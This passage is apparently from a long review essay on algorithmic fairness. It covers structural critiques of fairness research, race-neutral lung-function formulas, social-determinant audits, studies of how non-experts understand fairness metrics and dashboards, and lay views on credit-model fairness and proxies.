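These figures describe a young field as it was several years ago, and they measure something weaker than attention to social structure. A paper that proposed a new way to equalise error rates between Black and white defendants could count as strong without mentioning policing, because tackling unequal impact was its main subject. Structural analysis may therefore have been rarer than the 26% suggests. The scheme also had no good place for a study of China's social credit system, which is about an institution. Still, a paper about privacy or explanations can be useful without discussing unequal impact. The coders agreed closely, which shows that they applied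 the categories consistently, but not that the categories captured what the critics care about.

Birhane and colleagues' closer reading of papers that cited ProPublica's COMPAS investigation gives more direct evidence on whether the field neglects social structure. They found that most of these papers used the case to make predictions fairer, without examining how the police had produced the arrest data or whether a better tool would do marginalised groups more harm than good. They give examples but don't report how many papers fit this pattern. They also discuss exceptions, including a study of racial bias in arrest records and an auditing toolkit that researchers developed with community organisers.

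Whether a paper is labelled "inadequate" can depend heavily on political judgement. One paper that received the label describes a system, built with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, to prepare social services for people likely to be arrested again. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that its authors wanted to put predictions of rearrest to better use and discussed equity well. They object that the paper barely considers racism in criminal justice or how the people concerned would experience the programme. Someone who thinks reformers should work within the courts could see the same system as a step away from punishment.

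The claim that fairness research protects unjust institutions has the weakest support. Birhane and colleagues argue that making tools like COMPAS fairer helps maintain a punitive system. They cite Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who helped automate American banking and argued in 1976 that computers had allowed existing hierarchies to survive. The effect is plausible, but neither they nor Hoffmann identifies a court or agency that kept a practice because a fairness test gave a favorable result.

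### Has the field changed since 2021?

Interest in social inequality has grown quickly, but it is not always deep. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 202 papers from fairness conferences and from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. Before 2018, each field produced fewer than five papers a year on equity. Annual output then grew up to sixfold. Only 27% of the reviewed papers explained what they meant by equity, and some mentioned equity only to motivate research on something else.

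The March 2026 comparison by Valença and de Souza Santos seems to show that engineering and the human sciences still approach AI fairness very differently. Of the 25 human-sciences articles, 20 said that AI practitioners fail to deal with the complexity of social life, and seven argued that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, can never be fair. Of the 45 engineering reviews, 39 covered ways to adjust a model, and only nine covered institutional or ethical frameworks.

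Part of this contrast comes from how the articles were selected. One criterion for including a human-sciences article was that it criticised engineers' approaches to fairness, so it is not surprising that most did. The importance of context was also the most frequently named challenge in the engineering reviews. Software engineers seem to know about the problem but have few methods for dealing with it.

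In *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) found that only 519 (1.32%) of the 39,203 citations in 515 FAccT papers from 2022 to 2024 were to leading medical journals. This is weak evidence that the field neglects social structure, because many FAccT papers have nothing to do with medicine. The count also excludes general journals such as *Science* and does not cover sociology, law or history. Seven reports in which medical societies reconsidered the use of race in clinical formulas, in turn, cited no papers from FAccT or major machine learning conferences.

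### What measurement can expose

The critics' best examples often depend on measurement. Birhane and colleagues praise landmark studies that exposed harm to real people, including one that found face analysis much less accurate for Black women than for white men. That finding required counting errors by group. In 2020 Rediet Abebe and colleagues called this role of computing "diagnostic" because computing can reveal a social problem that it cannot solve.

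A harm that fairness metrics miss may still be measurable in other ways. Valença and de Souza Santos give the example of Uber drivers in Rio de Janeiro who died after navigation software sent them through areas that militias control. They point out that no fairness metric captures how the software interacts with local violence. But a map of attacks on drivers would show the danger, so the case is mainly an argument for collecting different data.

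Still, a measurement exposes a structural problem only if someone follows it up. If Birhane and colleagues are right, most researchers who cited ProPublica used its data to test new formulas instead of asking about policing in Broward County.

### How much of a gap is social?

Claims about social structure also need evidence, and a recent change in lung testing illustrates why. Doctors test a patient's lungs by comparing how much air the patient can blow out with what they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. A standard 2012 formula also used race and predicted lower values for Black patients. If pollution or dangerous work had damaged their lungs, some of the damage would count as normal, and a doctor might miss a disease. In 2022 researchers introduced a race-averaged formula, which the main American and European lung societies now recommend for everyone.

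Removing race looks like a way to avoid assumptions about why groups differ. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that the new formula makes one anyway:

implied social share = (new prediction − old prediction for Black patients) / (old prediction for white patients − old prediction for Black patients)

Suppose the old formula predicts a volume of 3.5 litres for a white man and 3.0 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, and the new one predicts 3.31 litres for both. The prediction for the Black man rises by 0.31 litres, or 62% of the 0.5-litre gap. This is the right correction if social and environmental conditions cause 62% of the gap.

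Using US health survey data, Adibi and Sadatsafavi found that the new formula implicitly attributes 62% of the gap for Black adults and 39% of the gap for Asian adults to social conditions. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues had attributed only 26.3% and 6.6% to social conditions. Those earlier estimates could be too low if the survey missed some harmful exposures, and the rest of the gap is not necessarily biological. But people designing a formula still have to choose a number, and they can't derive it from the claim that the gap is structural.

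Errors in either direction can hurt people. Doctors who expect too little of a patient's lungs may overlook a disease, and an employer who expects too much may turn away a healthy applicant for a job such as firefighting, which requires good lung function. In 1978 the US workplace safety regulator required a race adjustment in its rules on cotton dust to prevent employers from discriminating against Black applicants, but the same kind of adjustment can delay treatment in a clinic.

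Formal fairness research could have helped medical researchers here. They had to discover by experiment that one formula would not suit both purposes, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that this was predictable from the mathematical conflict between fairness measures.

### What a developer can change

Developers can also reply that they work on models because models are what they control. A developer can retrain the lender's model within weeks but cannot raise wages in group B's neighbourhoods.

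This is a good reason for some people to specialise in models, but not for describing the model as the whole problem. Hoffmann complains that researchers who propose technical fixes often dismiss structural causes as someone else's responsibility. Developers may also have more influence than the reply suggests, because they can question whether to build a system at all.

In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), Hollanek, Pi and colleagues describe a compliance tool they helped to build for the EU's AI Act. They explain that the act assumes a company will build its system, while their tool also covers whether to build it. Before choosing fairness metrics, a team has to define the problem, consider whether injustice contributes to it and justify using AI instead of the alternatives. The paper leaves user testing to other publications, so it does not show whether any team has abandoned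 a project as a result. A company that hopes to sell a system has an obvious incentive to find that AI is justified.

### Green's substantive fairness

In response to the critics' charge, Ben Green proposes evaluating the policy around an algorithm before the algorithm itself. Green calls the usual approach "formal" algorithmic fairness because researchers using it check whether a single decision procedure treats people properly. The alternative, "substantive" algorithmic fairness, starts from the inequality that the decision might worsen. Reformers can then reduce the social inequality that makes one group look riskier, and limit how often and how severely decisions punish people for that risk.

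For COMPAS, the first response would be to improve conditions in neighbourhoods with high arrest rates. The second would be to detain fewer people or to make the consequences of a high score less severe. The sentencing rule described earlier gave everyone labelled high-risk twelve months in jail, so unequal error rates meant that Black defendants who would not reoffend served an average of 2.6 extra months. If the sentence were three months, the same error rates would mean about 0.6 extra months.

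The proposal reduces the mathematical conflict but does not remove it, because a court that sorts people by an imperfect score still has to choose which errors to equalise when base rates differ. Shorter sentences might also harm victims of crime, which reformers would need to consider. Most of these changes require legislation, so the proposal is more useful to officials than to a developer with a deadline. A developer could still follow part of it by telling a court how much of the harm comes from the sentence and how much from the score.

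### Measuring the conditions of a place

Tang and colleagues, who include Kasirzadeh, want to bring social structure into the measurements themselves. Their audit method has three main steps.

1. Choose a social determinant, such as school funding per pupil. Everyone in the same place or institution shares its value. Where analysts calculate it from data about individuals, the boundaries must not depend on the residents' characteristics. The racial make-up of a redlined district fails this test, because officials drew the district's borders by race.
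2. Attach that value to each person's record. This usually requires an address, which can reveal who someone is. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest locking addresses away and giving developers only a derived figure, such as a score for how deprived the area is.
3. Compare outcomes between places as well as between groups. "Social determinant parity" is the counterpart of demographic parity, with levels of deprivation in place of race or sex.

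The second step is difficult because the usual test data leave out location. The Adult dataset, a standard choice for evaluating fairness methods, contains no addresses.

The loan example shows what the method could add. Suppose 700 applicants from group A and 300 from group B live in less deprived areas, and the numbers are reversed in more deprived ones.

| Approved | Less deprived areas | More deprived areas | All areas |
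|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 455 of 700 (65%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) |
| Group B | 195 of 300 (65%) | 245 of 700 (35%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |

The totals are the same as before, but within each kind of area the two groups now have the same approval rate. The ratio between areas is 0.54, much worse than the 0.786 between groups. A report that compared only groups would miss the 300 people in group A who face the same low approval rate as their neighbours in group B, just as it would miss Sandy.

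The comparison between groups is still necessary, even if the lender treats both groups equally within each area. Equal treatment within areas does not excuse the lender if redlining explains why most of group B lives in deprived areas, or if the lender chose to score by area in order to refuse group B.

Tang and colleagues tested the idea on two real datasets. In California census data for 2023, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. A diagnostic that compared people by race and sex would put all these women in one group. But the index they used ranks areas by socio-economic disadvantage, so some of the income gap is to be expected from how the areas were ranked. The pattern also does not show that living in a deprived area lowers a woman's income, since people with low incomes often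 cannot afford to live elsewhere.

The second dataset, which is more informative, covers about 54,000 breast cancer screenings in one US health system that used the same screening guideline everywhere. White women in the poorest areas had their first screening more than three years later on average than white women in the richest areas, and nearly five years later at the median. Neither race nor sex can explain this gap, because the comparison includes only white women.

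To estimate what closing the gap might achieve, Tang and colleagues ran a simulation:

1. They created 100,000 simulated people in each region and used national cancer rates to decide who developed breast cancer, and at what age.
2. They distributed 10,000 screenings and drew the age of each person's first screening from the real data.
3. They counted an early detection whenever the screening came no later than the cancer.

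In the simulation, sending all the screenings to the poor region produced about 1,367 early detections. When its residents followed the rich region's screening pattern, the number rose 7%, to about 1,461. The simulation assumes that the pattern can change and does not test a way to change it, such as a new clinic or better bus service. Tang and colleagues caution against reading the result as a causal claim about barriers to care.

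Their remaining argument is a theorem about college admissions, meant to show that a remedy based only on race can create new disadvantages. In the model, minority applicants are more likely to live in a poor region, and region affects how well prepared applicants are, but race makes no further difference. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and a college has 200 places. If it reserves 72 places for minority applicants, it admits 24% of them and 18.3% of everyone else, a ratio of 1.31. By the theorem, the quota then sets a higher bar for a non-minority applicant from the poor region than for a minority applicant from the rich one, unless there is some score that applicants from the rich region are at least 1.31 times as likely to reach as those from the poor one.

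With 90 reserved places, the ratio rises to 1.91, so the condition is harder to meet. It also becomes harder to meet as the regions become more equal, so a fixed quota is more likely to have this side effect as structural injustice declines. However, much of this depends on the assumption that race makes no difference within a region. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out discrimination within schools. If teachers have treated a minority student in the rich region worse than her classmates, a lower bar may correct for that.

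A city can improve a social determinant by funding a school or opening a clinic, but nobody can treat an applicant's race as something to improve. Some technical readers object that a social determinant is just another sensitive attribute, and they are right about the calculation, since the loan table uses the same division for areas as for groups. The city could use the lender's table to see where to look, but it would take local research to find out why people there struggle to repay.

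## Whether non-experts understand fairness measures

A city official, refused applicant or journalist who wants to use the lender's table to decide where to look for problems first has to read it correctly. Researchers have tested whether people without training in machine learning can do this, and the results depend a lot on what counts as understanding. The table below separates four abilities, using demographic parity and the loan model as an example.

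| Ability | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the rule | What does demographic parity require? | Equal approval rates in both groups |
| Apply it | The lender approves 560 of 1,000 applicants in group A. How many of 1,000 must it approve in group B? | 560 |
| Predict a change | What happens to the approval ratio if the lender approves 50 more people in group B? | It rises from 0.786 to 0.875 |
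| Explain it | Why could a model that makes no mistakes fail? | Fewer people in group B would repay, so approving exactly those who would repay gives unequal approval rates |

Tests of whether people can explain or apply a fairness measure assess their objective understanding. Researchers usually measure felt understanding, or how well people believe they understand, by asking them. Agreeing with a measure is separate from both. A loan officer might explain demographic parity perfectly and still think it a bad rule, while a customer might approve of it without being able to apply it.

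### A quiz about lollipops and job offers

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, ran the first systematic test. They presented each measure as a rule that a decision maker must follow, without mentioning algorithms. Their first survey covered only demographic parity. Its 147 participants roughly matched the US population in ethnicity and education. Each read about one of three decisions: a teacher giving out lollipops for art projects, a manager giving awards to employees, or a manager sending job offers.

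Nine questions followed. One was how many women must get offers if 100 men and 200 women apply and 10 men get offers (the answer is 20). Another was whether the rule always lets the manager hire only the most qualified applicants (it doesn't).

Participants answered 6.2 of the nine questions correctly on average. Seven questions had two possible answers and two had four, so someone guessing at random would get about four right. Scores did not clearly differ between scenarios, although participants thought the hiring decision deserved about 15 hours of effort and the lollipop decision about three.

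The second survey had 349 participants and used only the hiring scenario. Each participant saw one of four rules:

- Demographic parity.
- Equal opportunity, worded negatively: employers must turn down equal shares of qualified men and qualified women.
- Equal rates of job offers to unqualified men and unqualified women.
- Equalized odds, which combines the two previous rules.

The average score was 53%. Participants found the negatively worded rule hardest, scoring 11 percentage points lower on it than on demographic parity after adjustment for education. Several did not understand why an employer would ever reject a qualified candidate. The wording may have caused part of the difficulty. A lender that refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in each group also approves 80% of those in each group, and the second description seems easier to follow, but the survey did not test a positively worded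 version.

The comparison between rules is also less reliable than it looks. Saha and colleagues dropped many questions because they were poor indicators of overall understanding, and the dropped questions differed by rule. They kept seven for demographic parity and four for the hardest rule. Random guessing would earn about 43% on the first set and 38% on the second, and this difference could account for some of the 11-point gap.

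Education made a larger difference than the choice of rule. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school. This matters because people with less education may be more exposed to automated decisions and have fewer other ways to challenge them.

### Answering by one's own idea of fairness

In pilot interviews, Saha and colleagues noticed that some people ignored the stated rule and answered according to their own idea of fairness. So the researchers told survey participants to apply only the rule, and asked afterwards whether they had. In the first survey, 57 of 146 people admitted using their own ideas at least partly. Those 57 averaged under five correct answers, compared with 7.1 for people who said they had used only the rule. In the second survey, half the participants admitted using their own ideas.

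Saha and colleagues conclude that these people had failed to understand the rule rather than rejected it, because they explained it less well and were less likely to object to it. This is plausible, but the way the quiz was marked also ties scores to people's own views of fairness. Someone who believes that a fair manager hires the best candidates will naturally answer that a fair rule always allows this, and lose a point. Either way, a researcher who asks people whether they support demographic parity may get answers about a different rule.

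People who disliked a rule tended to understand it better. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers, and those who agreed averaged 5.5. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule may notice its drawbacks, and they worry that people who don't understand it are less likely to protest. But the link was very weak in the second survey (a correlation of −0.11, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Education could also explain part of the link if better-educated people do better on the quiz and are more critical.

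### The FairAware dashboard

A quiz about a written rule does not show whether people can use a measure inside a software tool. *EARN Fairness* (2024) and later Luo and colleagues explained eight measures to non-experts and asked which they preferred. Verheyden and colleagues object that earlier tools of this kind were designed on the assumption that people understood the measures. They tested this assumption with FairAware, a recruitment dashboard they designed with human resources (HR) specialists.

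FairAware reports on a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. Bias here means that some groups hear about fewer suitable jobs, since the program does not rank or reject applicants. Verheyden and colleagues invented 10,000 candidates and built disparities into the data. Women, for example, had two fewer skills on average and were more likely to have a gap in their employment history.

The dashboard has four measures:

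- Group balance compares a group's rate of suggestions with the average rate. In the loan example, the average approval rate is 50%, so group B's balance would be −6 percentage points.
- Impact ratio divides a group's rate by that of the most favoured group. Group B's would be 79%.
- Consistency checks whether similar candidates get the same result.
- What-if fairness is the attribute-flip test.

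The first two both express demographic parity, once as a difference and once as a ratio. The home page then combines all four into an overall fairness score. It converts each measure to a common scale on which higher is better, multiplies it by a weight that the user can change, and adds up the results:

Overall score = Σ (weight × rescaled measure)

The overall score depends on the user's priorities as well as on how the program treats people. Suppose a group scores 80 for group balance, 70 for impact ratio, 90 for consistency and 100 for what-if fairness. With equal weights, its overall score is 85. If a user gives the first two measures 40% each and the others 10% each, the score is 79. Reversing those weights makes it 91.

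The home page lists the three groups with the lowest scores, and users can look up others, such as women aged 18 to 33. On an "experiment" page they can change the weights or redefine groups, for example by choosing different age bands. A "causal analysis" page shows a graph of seven attributes, such as gender and work experience, with thicker lines for stronger relationships. Despite the page's name, the lines show only correlations, so if women in the data have less work experience, a thick line between gender and work experience does not establish why.

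### What 70 people learned in one session

Verheyden and colleagues recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online. Each participant worked through a nine-minute tutorial, took a test, spent about 17 minutes on three tasks with the dashboard, and then took the same test again. For the tasks, participants had to name the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice, set weights that matched their own priorities, and find out which other attributes might explain the disadvantage.

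The median test score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. HR employees did no better than job seekers, even though they knew more about hiring. It is unclear how much the dashboard contributed to the small improvement, because there was no comparison group and people may do slightly better on a test the second time they see it. But the first test came after the tutorial, so the improvement excludes anything participants had already learned from the tutorial.

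The scores also measure something narrower than understanding of fairness measures. Questions involving the overall score carried 72% of the marks, while direct questions about the definitions of the measures carried only 16%. One question was what would happen to an overall score of 77% if group balance changed from 1.3% to −20%, and the answer was that it would fall. Someone could understand demographic parity well and still do badly because they had not worked out how FairAware combines its measures.

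Nearly half of the marks were for written explanations, which are harder than choosing from a list. In the first test, 40 participants picked the right meaning for an impact ratio of 0.75, but 16 of them scored zero when asked to explain the measure in their own words, although the correct option was still on the screen. Of the 30 people who had not picked the right meaning, 11 got full marks for their explanations. Carelessness or reluctance to type may therefore explain some of the low scores.

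Impact ratios can confuse specialists too. In their discussion, Verheyden and colleagues give the belief that a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair as an example of a mistake. By the paper's own definition, this belief would be correct, at least on this measure, because a ratio close to 1 means that a group does nearly as well as the most favoured one.

### Finding the worst-off group without understanding the score

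Despite the low test scores, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Most of the others gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "women", and only four named the wrong group. People who understood the measures better were no more likely to succeed. Successful participants spent longer on the task and tended to be younger. The extra time may reflect greater care, so the others might not have succeeded even if they had spent longer.

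The task did not require much understanding, because FairAware does the calculation and marks good and bad results in traffic-light colours. A participant could choose an attribute, find the lowest overall score and write down the group next to it.

This is enough to raise an alarm. An HR employee who sees that candidates over 54 have the lowest score can ask the supplier why, and a job seeker could take the same result to a union or a journalist. Judging the reply requires more knowledge. If someone complains about the loan model's approval ratio, the lender might answer that its error rates are equal. To see what the lender has left unexplained, the person would need to know that the two measures count different people.

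To choose the weights, users also need to understand how the measures overlap, as well as spot a low score. A user who does not know that group balance and impact ratio measure nearly the same thing could weight all four measures equally and unintentionally count demographic parity twice. Verheyden and colleagues argue that a confident user who has skimmed the dashboard once does not provide the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

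The study's results may overstate or understate how well people would understand the dashboard at work. The participants' answers had no consequences, and all of them were new to the dashboard. An HR employee who used it every month would probably learn more from it. But real data would lack the disparities that the researchers had planted, and might be harder to interpret.

### Feeling that one understands

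After using FairAware, participants rated how well they understood it. These ratings correlated more strongly with how comfortable they had earlier said they were with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). People who found the work more demanding also felt they understood less, although their test scores were not clearly lower. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people feel they understand a tool when it looks familiar, whether or not they actually understand it.

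This may overstate the mismatch. The rating questions were mostly about using the system, such as whether participants would know how to get the advice they needed next time. Someone who could find the worst-off group but not explain the overall score could honestly give a high rating and still fail the test. Comfort and felt understanding are also self-ratings, so a confident person will tend to score high on both. The evidence that familiarity does not improve real understanding is weaker still. Comfort with fairness measures correlated with test scores at 0.20, and with only 70 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between zero and about 0.4.

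Still, what participants said about particular parts of the dashboard did not reliably match what they did with them. Only ten participants used the causal page for the third task, the task it was designed for. Seven participants called it the most helpful page, but only two of them had used it for that task. Five participants who said the graph was hard to interpret answered the questions about it correctly.

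Saha and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39) between participants' self-rated understanding and their quiz scores in the first survey, but none in the second. Fifteen people in the second survey described themselves as experts in machine learning, but self-rated expertise was not related to scores in either survey. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff understand a diagnostic should therefore test them as well as ask whether they understand it.

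### Plain labels, counts and charts

Some of the difficulty comes from how tools present their results. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) first showed people the standard four-way table for COMPAS, with headings such as "false positive". In a survey of 102 people, 98% had trouble with these terms. One interviewee wondered whether "positive" meant that a defendant was high-risk or had reoffended.

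Shen and colleagues then randomly assigned 483 people to one of five versions of the table and asked them 11 questions. For each question, people had to find a number, compare two groups, work out a percentage, or predict how the tool would label a new defendant.

| Presentation | Correct answers (of 11) | Felt understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Table with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
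| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.9 | 4.8 |

Plain labels such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended" helped most, improving both people's measured understanding and their sense of how well they understood. Among the versions with plain labels, only the flow chart clearly beat the table overall, but people did not feel they understood it better. Shen and colleagues suggest that its unfamiliar design may have put them off. A company that chose a format by asking customers which one seemed clearest could therefore reject the one that works best.

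Plain labels mostly helped people find the right number, but did not clearly improve their answers to the questions about comparisons and percentages. Two of those questions were about the share of people with no new arrest who had a high-risk label, and the share of people with a high-risk label who had no new arrest. ProPublica mixed up these two shares in its reply to Northpointe. The flow chart did improve scores on the comparison and percentage questions, perhaps because it shows which group each number is drawn from.

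Counts can also make such questions easier. Suppose someone wants to know how many approved applicants in group B will repay. In percentages, the information is that 40% of the group would repay, and that the model approves 80% of those people and 20% of the rest. The reader has to calculate

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.727

If a lender approves 320 people who would repay and 120 who would not, the share of approved people who would repay is 320 out of 440. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, explain that counts like these make it clearer who belongs to which group and simplify the arithmetic.

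*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) reviewed twenty years of experiments with problems of this kind, many of them about medical tests. Average success rates were 24% with counts and 4% with probabilities, so most people got the answer wrong even with counts. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) tested 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Predictive parity requires the same calculation, though these experiments did not test fairness measures.

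Counts can mislead when a tool leaves out the totals. The loan model refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in each group, but group A has more of them, so the model refuses 120 in group A and 80 in group B. Those counts alone make group A look worse off. A tool could prevent this mistake by showing "120 of 600" and "80 of 400".

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, used counts rather than ratios in an interactive tool because they considered counts easier to explain, but they did not compare the two. Their tool let people adjust a model that predicts reoffending and see how reducing one kind of error increased another. People without a tool answered 36.7% of the questions about these trade-offs correctly, compared with 55.8% for people who explored a four-way table and 65.6% for people who had the same information as text. The difference between the two formats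 could be due to chance. All three groups rated their own understanding at about 5.3 to 5.5 out of 7. There were only two trade-off questions. Everyone also had to pass a short quiz on the background before starting, so the results may not hold for people who would have failed it.

### When a format changes the choice

Presentation can also change people's choices, but those choices don't show whether people understand what they are choosing. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, asked people to pick one of two investment models. One paid men and women the same return, while the other paid more on average but favoured one sex. In the first experiment, with 1,326 participants, people picked the fairer model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% of the time when they saw bar charts.

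A second experiment tested eight wordings and four chart designs on fewer pairs of models. Wording and design made little difference, and this time bar charts led to fair choices slightly more often than text did (42.7% against 41.0%). Gaba and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments directly because the second used only a few of the possible returns. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to make text the general rule.

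Picking the fairer model is a poor measure of comprehension, because someone who understood the numbers may have picked the unfair model for its higher return. Participants who did better on a short test of quantitative reasoning picked the fairer model less often.

The third experiment is more worrying for dashboards that give verdicts. When a chart had no warning, participants chose the fairer model 38.0% of the time. The label "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" raised this to 54.2% when placed above the unfair model. Placing the same label above the fair model lowered it to 25.4%, even though the chart showed that model paying men and women equally. A red or green mark on a fairness dashboard could have a similar effect, so a poorly chosen threshold may mislead people who could have read the numbers correctly.

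### Comprehension checks inside the tool

Verheyden and colleagues recommend adding short questions to the dashboard. For example, a pop-up could ask whether the overall score would rise, fall or stay the same if a group's balance got worse. The software could mark the answer immediately and show a brief explanation to anyone who got it wrong. The researchers have not tested whether these questions improve understanding, or whether people would just click through them.

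Someone could answer the pop-up correctly by assuming that worse results lower the score, without knowing what group balance is. A harder question would test whether readers know who is being counted. The lender's dashboard could say that the model approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in group B, then ask how many of the group's 1,000 applicants that is. The right answer is 320, because only 400 of them would repay. A reader who answers 800 has taken 80% of all the applicants.

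Verheyden and colleagues would also use comprehension checks to weight each person's opinion when a group chooses a fairness policy. This could stop people who confidently misread a measure from steering the discussion. But if scores depend on education as strongly as they did in the survey by Saha and colleagues, it would also give less say to people with less schooling, some of whom may know best how a refusal affects someone. Organisers could avoid this by using wrong answers to find out which explanations need rewriting, and letting everyone try again before they vote.

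## What non-experts themselves count as unfair

When researchers ask non-experts how they would judge a credit model, hardly any choose demographic parity, the most widely used measure. Few raise the questions about history and power that critics of fairness toolkits consider essential. Many simply want irrelevant facts not to count against people.

### Twenty-six people judge a credit model

For *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues met non-experts one at a time for nearly two hours each. Participants explored a model trained on 1,000 German credit records, each with 20 features, or pieces of information, such as age, savings and whether the applicant had registered a telephone. They picked the features they did not want the model to discriminate on, matched each with one of eight fairness measures or one they invented, and said how much unfairness they would accept. The analysis covers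 26 people and 128 pairings of a feature with a measure.

| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Attribute-flip test | 31 |
| Custom measure | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates among people who share a relevant feature, such as the same type of job. Most custom measures combined existing ones, for example by requiring both equal opportunity and passing a flip test. Twenty participants used different measures for different features.

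Participants also chose many features that the law does not protect. Experts who use these records usually check age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Each participant chose about six features, and together they chose every feature except the amount of credit. They chose gender and foreign-worker status 21 times each and age 20 times, but 15 people also chose the telephone, which one of them called "just nonsense" as a basis for a decision. Ten chose the purpose of the loan, often because they thought a lender should not judge people's plans.

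Participants accepted little unfairness, on average 6% when they applied the flip test to age and 3.2% when they applied equalized odds to foreign workers. Practitioners commonly allow a 10-point gap between groups, but the comparison is loose because the percentages mean different things. A 6% limit on the flip test would allow 12 of 200 applicants to get a different outcome if only their age were changed, while a 6-point limit on a gap would allow approval rates of 56% for one group and 50% for another.

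The figures also leave out a popular view, because Luo and colleagues wanted to study judgements about a model's results and excluded answers about which features the model should use. They dropped four people entirely for this reason, and some answers from three others.

### Criteria that people wrote themselves

A follow-up study put those answers back. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people to describe fairness in their own words before showing them any measures. The participants then turned their ideas into precise criteria, with help from a researcher and an interactive tool. They produced 47 criteria:

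- 18 concerned which features the model may use, or how much weight each may have.
- 15 applied an existing measure unchanged.
- 8 combined existing measures.
- 6 were new measures of the model's results.

Ten of the 18 criteria about features excluded some features outright. One participant ruled out gender, foreign-worker status and telephone. Another would include gender and age but give them no weight, and would give the most weight to credit history.

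Three participants set a limit on the share of creditworthy applicants the model could refuse, without comparing groups. Comparisons between groups can't capture this complaint, because a model that refused 90% of creditworthy applicants in every group would still satisfy equal opportunity.

Six of the 18 participants thought about historical bias, such as prejudice against women, while working out their criteria. But none of the resulting types of criteria concerns why fewer people in one group can repay, or who gave the lender its power. This is weak evidence that non-experts reject the structural critique, because the tool let them combine features, predictions and recorded outcomes, so someone who wanted cheaper credit for a redlined neighbourhood had no obvious way to express that.

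### A model that ignores sex

Researchers call leaving an attribute out of a model "fairness through unawareness". A model that leaves out sex always passes the flip test for sex, but a model that uses sex can also pass if sex never changes a decision.

Both ideas are appealing because they match the common belief that a person's sex or race has nothing to do with whether they deserve a loan, and because they apply to the individual rather than to an average. They are also easy to explain. In *EARN Fairness*, a study in which non-experts negotiated over measures, one participant preferred the flip test to consistency because nobody would have to explain what a "neighbour" is.

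The main difficulty is that other features, called proxies, can carry much of the same information. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying, and the only input to its model is whether an applicant has had a career break.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 72 of 90 would repay | 48 of 60 would repay |
| Career break | 2 of 10 would repay | 32 of 40 would repay |

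Among people without a break, 80% would repay, so the model approves them all. Among people with a break, 34 of 50 would repay, or 68%, so it refuses them all. It therefore approves 90 men and 60 women and turns away 32 women who would have repaid, but its flip rate for sex is zero.

If the lender added sex to the model, it would find that a career break is a bad sign only in men. It would then approve all 100 women and the same 90 men as before. The number of creditworthy people it refuses would fall from 34 to two, but eight more borrowers would default. The new model would also fail the flip test badly. The ten refused men would have been approved as women, and the 40 women with career breaks would have been refused as men, so a quarter of all decisions would depend on sex. Using sex in this way would also be direct discrimination.

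Participants could detect some proxies because they applied the flip test to any feature they distrusted. Someone who flipped the career break would find that every decision changed. But they would have to suspect that feature first, and a lender cannot stop every useful feature from affecting its decisions.

### Can sex change while everything else stays fixed?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a deeper objection to changing a person's recorded sex while holding the rest of the record fixed. They argue that this treats sex as a separate trait that causes other things, such as a choice of career, when many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society.

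Their analogy is Catholicism. Sunday Mass, the authority of the Pope and belief in the resurrection help make Catholicism what it is, so they are not effects of being Catholic. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all Catholics replaced Mass with a Saturday service at a Jewish temple, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. It is therefore unclear what someone would be measuring if they tried to separate the effect of being Catholic from all these beliefs and practices.

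Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to a well-known case, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. A standard causal analysis compares men and women who chose the same department, and treats any remaining gap as discrimination. They argue that this comparison leaves out the idea that mathematics is for men, which is part of the social meaning of sex and part of the reason people worry about sex discrimination.

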